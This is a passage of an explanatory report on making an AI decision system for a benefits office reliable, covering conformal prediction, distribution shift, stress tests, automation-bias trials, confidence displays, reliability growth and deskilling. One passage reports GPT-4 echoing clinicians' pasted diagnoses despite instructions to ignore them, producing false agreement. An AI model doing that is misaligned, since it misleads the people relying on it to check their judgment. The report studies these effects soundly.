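Conformal prediction uses a model's probabilities, even unreliable ones, to produce a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a procedure that the benefits office could follow.

1. Collect *n* claims that developers did not use to build the software, and establish the right decision on each. The office already has 1,000 from its audit.
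2. Give each claim a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the right decision. If the right decision was to grant and the software gave that 95%, the score is 0.05. A high score means the software was badly wrong.
3. Choose how often the set may miss the right decision. Call this rate α, and suppose the office chooses 1%. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 1,001 × 0.99 is 990.99, so the office takes the 991st score. Suppose it is 0.9.
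4. For each new claim, keep every decision that would score 0.9 or less, which means every decision with a probability of at least 10%.

If the software gives a new claim 95% for granting and 5% for refusing, only "grant" stays in the set. If it gives 80% and 20%, both decisions stay, and the office refers the claim to a caseworker.

The guarantee holds because, if the new claim comes from the same population as the audited ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 991 is therefore 991 in 1,001, or 99%. This is true however bad the software's probabilities are, but bad probabilities will leave both decisions in the set for many more claims. The 5% referral rate in the abstention example is consistent with this rule. About 1,000 claims a year would get a single wrong decision, and the other 1,000 errors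 would be among the claims that keep both decisions.

The 99% is an average, and Hullman and colleagues note that people sometimes misread it as a guarantee about an individual case. The rate can also differ between groups. If 800 of the 1,000 misses were among the 20,000 claims from self-employed people and 200 were among the 80,000 claims from employees, the sets would contain the right decision for 96% of self-employed people's claims and 99.75% of employees' claims. The office could set a separate threshold for each group, but it would need enough audited claims from both.

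The average is also taken over the different samples of claims the auditors could have drawn, so the error rate for any one sample can differ from it. With 1,000 audited claims, the sets will usually miss the right decision between 0.5% and 1.7% of the time, even if nothing else goes wrong.

### What happens when the cases change

The rank argument fails if new claims differ from the audited ones. If the share of self-employed claimants rises from 20% to 50% and the software treats each group as before, the sets will leave out the right decision on about 2.1% of claims, twice the rate the office chose.

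Real shifts in the data can do much more damage than this. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, using sets of possible answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. Four of the five models met that target on test patients from the original dataset. On patients from a second dataset, the sets contained the right answer less than 25% of the time for all five models, while a coin toss between "disease" and "no disease" would have been right half the time.

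It is hard to predict how much a change in the data will reduce the reliability of conformal prediction. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight prediction tasks in a company's supply chain, with models built on data from before February 2020 and tested on data from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Although all eight tasks went through the same disruption, the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another.

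Systems that detect unfamiliar inputs compare new cases with the ones used to build the model and raise an alarm when they look different. In Lee's study, standard detectors raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but the size of the shift they measured had almost no relation to the damage, so the company couldn't tell from an alarm whether the change mattered.

A better predictor of the loss was how heavily a model relied on its most important input. The model that lost 77 points got 54% of its predictive weight from one input, while another that got 24% from its top input lost 8.5 points. There were exceptions, including a model that got 43% from its top input and lost almost nothing, and the pattern was much weaker for some other types of model. Lee presents this as an exploratory check. For the benefits office, the safer response to an alarm is to audit a fresh sample of claims.

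Some versions of conformal prediction adjust the threshold as recent errors become known. In Lee's study, one of them restored the average rate after a severe shift, but only by producing much less informative sets. The benefits office would then have to refer many more claims. It would also have to learn the right decisions quickly, which is difficult if audits take months.

### Looking for weak points on purpose

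Random tests are inefficient at finding rare faults. Every program in Knight and Leveson's experiment had passed 200 random cases before the main test. One fault that got through, a wrong variable in a calculation, caused 1,297 failures in a million tests. A program with only that fault would pass 200 random cases about 77% of the time.

In a stress test, testers choose difficult inputs. For the radar programs, these might have included points that almost lie on a straight line, where several of the shared faults appeared. At the benefits office, testers could try incomes a penny above and below the limit, missing payslips, and two versions of one employer's name, a mismatch that sometimes led Robodebt's software to count earnings twice. A stress test lowers *e* only if developers fix the faults it reveals. Its failure rate does not estimate *e*, because the inputs are unusual.

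In adversarial training, developers search for small changes to an input that make the model give a wrong answer, add the altered inputs to its training data with the right answers, and repeat the process. This is most useful when people have a reason to deceive the system, for example when a claimant has learned which job descriptions get approved. A model trained this way can still fail against a new kind of deception, and it may become less accurate on ordinary cases, so the office would have to measure *e* again afterwards.

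A simpler approach is to limit where the system operates. If the office used its software only for employees' claims, *e* would fall from 2% to 0.5%, and caseworkers would let 200 errors a year through. They would also have to decide 20,000 claims from self-employed people without the software. If they got 3% of those wrong, the total would be 800 wrong decisions a year instead of 1,400. This would take about 3,300 hours of work, four times as much as referring 5% of claims. But the limit depends only on the type of claim, so it works even if the software's probabilities are worthless.

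### Making mistakes cheaper to undo

Some wrong decisions will get past all these measures. The harm they do depends partly on what the system does by default until someone notices the error. On the Swedish railway, the default was a red signal, which delays passengers but keeps trains apart. Robodebt's default was a debt based on averaged income. A safer default would have been no debt until the department had evidence of the person's earnings in each fortnight.

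The safe default can differ between decisions in the same office. For someone who already receives benefits, the safe default is usually to keep paying while a caseworker checks. For a new claimant, holding the claim until a caseworker has time to review it may do as much harm as refusing it.

Appeals make decisions reversible, but only for people who use them. In the earlier example, 800 wrong refusals a year cost claimants £3,000 each, or £2.4 million in total, and 80 of those claimants appeal and win. If faster appeals cut the harm to £500 for each of those 80 people, they would save £200,000. The office could instead make every refusal provisional, keep paying the claimant for a few more weeks and tell them which income figure it had used. If that halved the average harm, it would save claimants £1.2 million. The office would have to weigh this saving against the money it paid to people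 it was right to refuse.

A second opinion also helps less if it comes from a similar system. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model picked at random. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of that gap may have been due to poor candidates whom every sensible employer would reject, rather than to errors the models share. But if another AI model reviews an appeal, it may well repeat the original mistake.

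### Measures that depend on someone noticing

Some of these measures work without anyone's attention, while others only produce a warning.

| Measure | What it lowers | Whose attention it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing faults that analysis or stress tests reveal | *e* | Nobody's, once the repair is in place |
| Adversarial training | *e* on deceptive inputs | Nobody's |
| Restricting the software to employees' claims | *e* | Nobody's, if the software enforces the limit |
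| Voting between programs or models | *e*, for mistakes that most of them don't share | Nobody's |
| Referring uncertain claims | The number of errors that pass | A caseworker's |
| Detecting unfamiliar claims | Nothing by itself | An auditor's |
| Provisional refusals | Severity | Nobody's, for the extra weeks of payment |
| Appeals | Severity | The claimant's |

Warnings become less useful as their number grows. When the office refers 5,000 claims that contain 1,000 errors, a caseworker finds an error in one referred claim in five, which is better than the one in eight for the sepsis alerts in Michigan. Suppose the office also flags 10,000 unfamiliar claims and finds that the software was wrong on 200 of them. Only 8% of the 15,000 claims now contain errors, and checking them all takes 2,500 hours. Caseworkers with less time than that will start to skim, and *a* will rise on the claims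 that the office meant to protect.

The office can make a warning harder to ignore by building it into the process. For a referred claim, the software could withhold its recommendation until the caseworker has entered her own decision. This keeps her from approving the claim with one click, but she can still decide it carelessly.

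## Do training, warnings and confidence displays correct people's trust?

Validation might show the benefits office that its software gets 2% of claims wrong, and that most of the errors involve self-employed people. Claimants benefit only if caseworkers then reject more of the wrong recommendations. Two linked randomised trials from Lahore, Pakistan, bear on whether people act on such information. One measured how much wrong advice hurt the performance of doctors trained to use AI, and the other tested a display that showed such doctors how far to trust the AI.

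### Trained doctors and planted errors

The first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in the summer of 2025. It gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases, but only for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI.

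Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. The 76.1% includes three cases with sound advice. If physicians did as well on those three as the error-free group did, they got about 62% of the other three right.

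The comparison group had good advice, so the 14 points are the difference between good and bad advice, not the net harm of using AI. Measuring the net harm would have required a third group with no AI. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points, or about the same. But 20 hours of training, some of it on exactly this problem, clearly didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice.

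### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a way to reduce automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. The group with the display scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

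The trials used different models, and no group in the second trial received error-free advice, so this does not show that about half of the 14 points were recovered.

Three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour of the light. The trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, names the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had also given the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

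The researchers tested the accuracy figure and the light together, but the two should work differently. The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it gives a physician no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. In Lee and See's terms, it can improve calibration but not resolution. It may also have misled physicians in this trial, because it described ChatGPT's ordinary performance on tests, while half the advice in the trial was wrong. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups of physicians: one that sees neither, one that sees only the figure, one that sees only the light, and one that sees both.

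The planted errors probably also made the light look more useful than it would be in practice. The researchers had inserted these errors, whereas in ordinary use GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes and may be just as confident of them when asked again. The other two models offer some protection, but Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, and the light is green when all three make the adviser's mistake.

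Suppose the benefits office installs such a light, and caseworkers accept 40% of wrong recommendations that have a red light and 90% of those that have a green one. If the light is red for 60% of the software's 2,000 yearly errors, caseworkers accept 480 of the red ones and 720 of the green ones, for a total of 1,200, down from 1,400 without a light. If the raters share most of the software's mistakes and the light is red for only 20% of the errors, the total rises to 1,600. On these numbers, the light reduces the total only if it is red for more than 40% of the errors.

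### More suspicion or better judgment?

A physician could raise her score in the second Lahore trial by distrusting all the advice. Half of it was wrong, so general suspicion would have helped about as often as it hurt. The 7.6 points is an average over cases with right and wrong advice, and very different behaviour could produce the same average.

For example, the display might have raised scores by 15.2 points when the advice was wrong and left them unchanged when it was right. Or it might have raised them by 20 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by 4.8 points when it was right. Either pattern gives an average gain of 7.6 points if half the advice is wrong. At the benefits office, where only 2% of the advice is wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by 0.3 points and the second would lower it by 4.3.

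Remedies should be tested on whether people reject wrong advice selectively, which means measuring both *a*, the share of wrong recommendations people accept, and the share of right ones they overturn. If a warning cut *a* from 70% to 50%, it would prevent another 400 errors a year at the office. But if it also raised the share of right recommendations that caseworkers overturn from 0.5% to about 0.9%, it would add as many errors as it prevented.

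### People follow the label, right or wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues took both measurements while displaying the AI's confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants first chose an answer alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice, and reversed on seven.

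Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after people saw advice with helpful confidence labels, but by only 2 points when the labels were misleading. When the labels misled, people who had started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it for wrong advice. The labels had a larger effect on how people responded to right advice. People who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it when the right advice was labelled low-confidence, but mostly switched when it was labelled high-confidence.

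Participants rejected advice selectively, but they did so by following the labels and showed little sign of judging the advice itself. An office that adds confidence labels therefore shifts part of the task of telling good advice from bad from its caseworkers to whatever produces the labels, and has to validate that too. All the advice in this experiment had a label, so the results don't show whether labels are better than none. The helpful and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles.

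*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on that comparison. In this online study, 201 people tried to identify plants and animals in photographs. Everyone saw an image-recognition model's suggestions in order of likelihood, and about half also saw the model's probability for each one, with a coloured bar. The suggestions and probabilities came from a real model, so the accuracy of the probabilities depended on how well that model estimated them.

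| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People before they saw any suggestions | 36% |
| People who saw ranked suggestions | 52% |
| People who also saw probabilities | 57% |
| The model's first suggestion | 59% |

People chose more accurately with the probabilities, although they would still have done slightly better by taking the first suggestion every time. They were no more confident with the probabilities than without them. Their average confidence was already slightly above their accuracy, so the gap narrowed as their accuracy rose. Warning people that a system is unsure can therefore improve their choices even when it doesn't make them feel less sure.

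### When does an explanation help?

An explanation ought to help people reject wrong advice if it makes the advice easier to check. Suppose the office's software recommends refusing a claim because the claimant earned £1,450 in March. A caseworker can compare that figure with the March payslip in a few seconds. If the software's reason is that the claimant's income pattern resembles those of other claimants who were refused, the caseworker can't check it, and it may still sound convincing.

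Research is mixed on whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. Fregosi and colleagues describe a "white-box paradox", in which an explanation leads people to believe that wrong advice is reliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in wrong recommendations.

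The format of an explanation can matter a great deal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist assessed 20 real cases with scans.

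| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. With the list, radiologists followed more of the wrong diagnoses and fewer of the right ones, the opposite of selective rejection. This is surprising because doctors use such lists themselves to avoid settling on an answer too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it.

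They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find the model's mistakes, but their figures support this only weakly. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and about as many when they saw little or no explanation. The clearer difference is that those who saw the reasoning followed more of the right diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so these radiologists had better advice. Their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant on the cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format.

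The figures for wrong diagnoses also rest on very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with the plain output and seven with the list. A few unusually convincing wrong diagnoses could account for part of the difference.

Radiologists in all the AI groups rated the AI's help about equally, even though those with the list followed most of the wrong diagnoses. So asking staff which display they find helpful is a poor way to choose one.

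Showing a model's reasoning can lead people to reject its advice when the reasoning is bad. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked several AI outputs by how willing they would be to rely on them. In 50 cases they rejected a model's reasoning because it was circular or invented, and in 49 of those they ranked its final output below first place. When they preferred a model's reasoning, they ranked its output first in 153 of 265 cases. A wrong recommendation is harder to catch when the reasoning is plausible, because the reader finds nothing in the explanation to object to.

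### Deciding before seeing the advice

An office can make its caseworkers commit to an answer before they see the software's. Researchers call this and similar measures cognitive forcing, because they make people think about a case when they otherwise might not. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher says that people who saw an AI's recommendation first deferred to it more, and so did physicians, especially when a language model's explanation came first.

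But people can defer less without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who has already given an answer may defend it whether it is right or wrong. In Cabitza and colleagues' six experiments, doctors decided before seeing the advice, and they erred more often by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs, point out disagreements and criticise both. One group saw the AI's assessment before answering, while the other answered first and could revise after seeing it.

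Clinicians who saw the AI's advice first averaged 85%, and those who answered before seeing it averaged 82% after revising, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87%, so deferring to it more would usually have raised a clinician's score. That may explain the AI-first group's advantage, which otherwise seems to count against deciding first. The trial provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong.

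The study did find a problem with deciding first, which comes from the software rather than from human psychology. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system, and GPT-4 seems to have copied them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when clinicians had entered their answers, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A clinician who takes this agreement as confirmation is counting her own opinion twice. The benefits office can avoid the problem by withholding the caseworker's answer from the software until it has made its recommendation.

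Both groups in this trial did better than clinicians using only conventional sources, who averaged 75%. In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with ordinary GPT-4 access gained almost nothing on the same set of cases. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gain in their trial to its design, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same both times. That is plausible, but their participants were also more used to AI, as only 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 75% also came from the initial answers of the group that decided first, so some of that group's gain may have come from looking at each case twice.

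Deciding first also takes time. To do it properly for every self-employed person's claim, caseworkers would need 3,300 hours a year, the same as without the software. With less time, some might enter "grant" every time just to see the software's recommendation.

### Incentives and accountability

Telling people they will answer for their mistakes might make them check more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Individual studies disagree, and few can show whether people became more selective about which advice they followed. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, financial incentives reduced reliance on the AI, but nearly all the advice was wrong, so even indiscriminate distrust would have helped.

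What people are held accountable for probably matters more than how accountable they feel. If the office disciplines caseworkers only for approving wrong recommendations, they are safest overturning anything doubtful. If they have to justify every override to a supervisor, they are safest approving. To reward selective rejection, the office would have to audit a sample of both approvals and overrides, and treat a wrong override as seriously as a wrong approval that does the same harm. None of these studies tested such a scheme.

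### How long would any of this last?

Almost all of this evidence comes from single sessions. The Lahore physicians each saw six cases, and the participants in Everett and colleagues' trial worked for an hour. Spitzer and colleagues say that long-term studies and field experiments are needed. In a session of six cases, a red light is new and probably gets attention. A caseworker at the benefits office would see lights all day for years and might start to ignore them, as operators in other industries have learned to ignore alarms that were usually false.

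There is even less evidence on training. Neither Lahore trial tested whether it reduces over-reliance, which would require training a random half of the participants and then giving everyone the same wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* says recent studies suggest that AI may help doctors more when they have been trained in it or work with it in a structured way. But this overall benefit could grow because trained doctors accept more good advice, even if they accept just as much bad advice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot course for second-year medical students, notes that research on automation bias at that stage of training remains limited.

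The office could run its own field experiment by showing the traffic light to a random half of its caseworkers and planting errors in the work of both halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in *a* from 70% to 50%, it would need about 93 planted errors in each half. Detecting a rise in wrongly overturned recommendations from 0.5% to 0.9% would take about 6,800 correct recommendations in each half. The office handles that many in about seven weeks and would have to audit only the ones that caseworkers rejected. Both samples would need to be larger if caseworkers differ a lot from one another. The office would also need to repeat the comparison a year later, when the light was no longer new.

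## Does the risk fall as systems mature?

The risk could fall over years of use in two ways. Use exposes faults that testing missed, and developers repair them, which lowers the machine error rate, *e*. Staff also see which claims the software gets wrong and learn where to check. Engineers have good evidence that repairs reduce failures, but it is much less certain that people get better at catching the failures that remain.

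### How fast repairs reduce failures

Reliability growth is the fall in failure rate as people find faults in use or testing and remove them. In the early 1960s J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the average failure rate to date against total operating time for several kinds of machinery. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line. Larry Crow of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) later turned this pattern into a statistical model, now called Crow-AMSAA. With claims in place of operating hours, it is:

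expected failures in the first *n* claims = *k* × *n*^*b*

The constant *k* sets the scale, and *b* shows whether the system is improving. Failures arrive at a constant rate if *b* is 1 and become rarer if it is below 1. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, which equals *b* times the average rate so far.

Suppose *b* is 0.5 for the benefits office's software and *k* is about 12.65.

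| Claims processed so far | Errors so far | Average error rate so far | Current error rate (*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 800 | 20% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 4% | 2% |
| 1,600,000 | 16,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

Progress slows because the common faults show up early and the remaining ones are rarer. To cut *e* from 2% to 0.5%, the office needs 16 times as many claims in total. At 100,000 claims a year, that would take another 15 years, during which 12,000 more errors would occur. If the office shared error reports with 14 others of the same size using the same software, it could reach 0.5% in one year. If *b* were 0.7, the same cut would take about 100 times as many claims.

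The curve describes what happens when people recognise errors, find their causes and fix them without adding new faults. People complained about Robodebt's income averaging for years, but officials kept the rule, so experience did not improve it. A good curve so far also doesn't guarantee that the next repair will work. Littlewood and Strigini listed growth models among the methods that can't establish extremely low failure rates before a system enters service. In 2011 they also complained that engineers had recorded little about which methods of building and checking software worked, despite twenty years of growing reliance on it.

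### Aviation's record

Commercial aviation is probably the best case for the view that risk falls as systems mature. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, making it about 39 times lower. Over the same decades, computers took over much of the flying.

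Reporting, investigation and regulation contributed to this along with automation. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system to which American pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Official investigators look for the causes of accidents, and under international rules their purpose is to prevent further accidents rather than assign blame. Regulators certify each aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and can order every operator of that design to repair a fault found in one aircraft.

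The benefits office would find this hard to copy. Everyone knows when an airliner crashes, but a claimant who wrongly loses £3,000 may never find out that the software made a mistake. Caseworkers also don't lose their own benefits when the software is wrong, whereas pilots share the danger with their passengers.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the main argument against expecting people to improve along with the machine. She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. As the machine improves, the operator gets less practice at the work an emergency will demand.

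Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but she observes that people can copy numbers without taking them in.

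Taking over is even harder, because manual skills fade without use and people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely need. An operator who has not been controlling a process also lacks a sense of its current state. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which nobody can do before an unexpected failure. She also worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Caseworkers who joined the benefits office after it adopted the software may never have learned to assess an irregular income.

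Relying on automation can go wrong even in aviation, as Air France Flight 447 showed in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

Regulators have responded by requiring practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) lists some of the American rules. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. The evidence for such rules is observational but fairly consistent. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent practice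 predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. But takeoffs and landings may not preserve every skill a pilot needs. Other simulator research found that pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the mental skills that manual flight requires.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She cautioned that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. She also advised against making the computer fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her warning limits how much the office could use seeded errors as practice. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the most spending on training.

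Her paper reasons mostly from industrial control rooms and includes few measurements. The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh later supported its claim about monitoring, at least for operators with other work to do. Recent papers extend the argument to AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that a user can keep prompting an agent and approving its actions while paying only superficial attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who always delegate a task may never learn the skills they would need to supervise it.

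### Detection rates after exposure to AI

Medicine provides the most direct test of whether AI weakens unaided performance. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the AI was on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

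In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they began using AI and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. It seems unlikely that they forgot how to recognize an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

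The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because the patients before and after were different people. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference to the result, but the clinics had also become busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), said the extra workload might have been responsible. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find.

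Another of the study's findings is a reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI on, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials have generally found that such AI raises detection. If detection did fall, the patients or the working conditions may have changed, or the AI may have made up for only part of a decline that it caused.

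A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
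|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its starting rate once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. These results don't necessarily contradict the Polish ones, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest any harm may wear off once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a signal for further research rather than a demonstrated effect, which seems right. Even a temporary effect would matter to the benefits office, though, because its caseworkers would be in the same position as the Polish doctors if the software stopped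 working for a day.

### Can complacency cancel the improvement?

Suppose repairs at the benefits office cut *e* from 2% to 0.5%, but caseworkers check less carefully, so that *a*, the share of wrong recommendations they accept, rises from 70% to 90%.

| | Claims a year | *e* | *a* | Wrong decisions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | 100,000 | 2% | 70% | 1,400 |
| After the repairs | 100,000 | 0.5% | 90% | 450 |
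| After, if caseworkers accept everything | 100,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 500 |
| After, with four times the claims | 400,000 | 0.5% | 90% | 1,800 |

Complacency alone can't cancel a cut this large, because *a* can't exceed 100%. Once the software errs on fewer than 1.4% of claims (the old *e* times the old *a*, or 2% × 70%), fewer wrong decisions pass than before, even if nobody checks anything. Complacency can cancel a smaller improvement, such as the drop in *e* to 1.5% in the earlier validation certificate example.

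Success also encourages an institution to use a system more widely. With four times as many claims, the number of wrong decisions that pass rises to 1,800, although each claimant's risk has still fallen from 1.4% to 0.45%. Whether this is a worse result depends partly on how the office would otherwise have decided the extra 300,000 claims. Total harm would also rise, even with no extra claims, if the office used the improved software for decisions where a mistake did more than about 3.1 times as much harm, such as stopping all of someone's benefits.

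With *e* at 0.5%, routine review also becomes hard to justify. Caseworkers now catch only 50 errors a year. If they spend a minute on each claim, each error caught takes about 33 hours of work. If they overturn more than about 0.05% of the correct recommendations, they add more errors than they remove. A manager looking at a normal year's figures could reasonably abolish the review. The best reason to keep some of it is that the software may one day fail badly, and somebody will have to recognise this and decide claims without it.

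Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping staff able to spot errors without an automated checker. In a numerical illustration, replacing the least informative checker with the most informative one raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. But the organisation then stops paying for routine practice, and when the checker first fails, staff detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% under the weaker checker. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from observing a workplace. The model still shows how staff can end up unprepared without anyone being complacent, because its managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it to save money.

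Retraining staff after a failure comes too late to help the first cases. Gan and Gan calculate that if staff lose 10% of their skill each period and retraining takes four periods to take effect, the organisation must start with about 37% more skill than it needs.

### When old evidence stops applying

A long record is evidence of a system's reliability only while the system and the cases it handles stay much the same. Boeing's 737 had been in service for about 50 years when a new version, the 737 MAX, crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor, and decades of flights in older versions provided no evidence about that software.

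Distribution shift can have the same effect without any change to the software. If a recession brings in many claimants with irregular incomes, or Parliament changes a benefit rule, last year's error rate was measured on a different set of claims.

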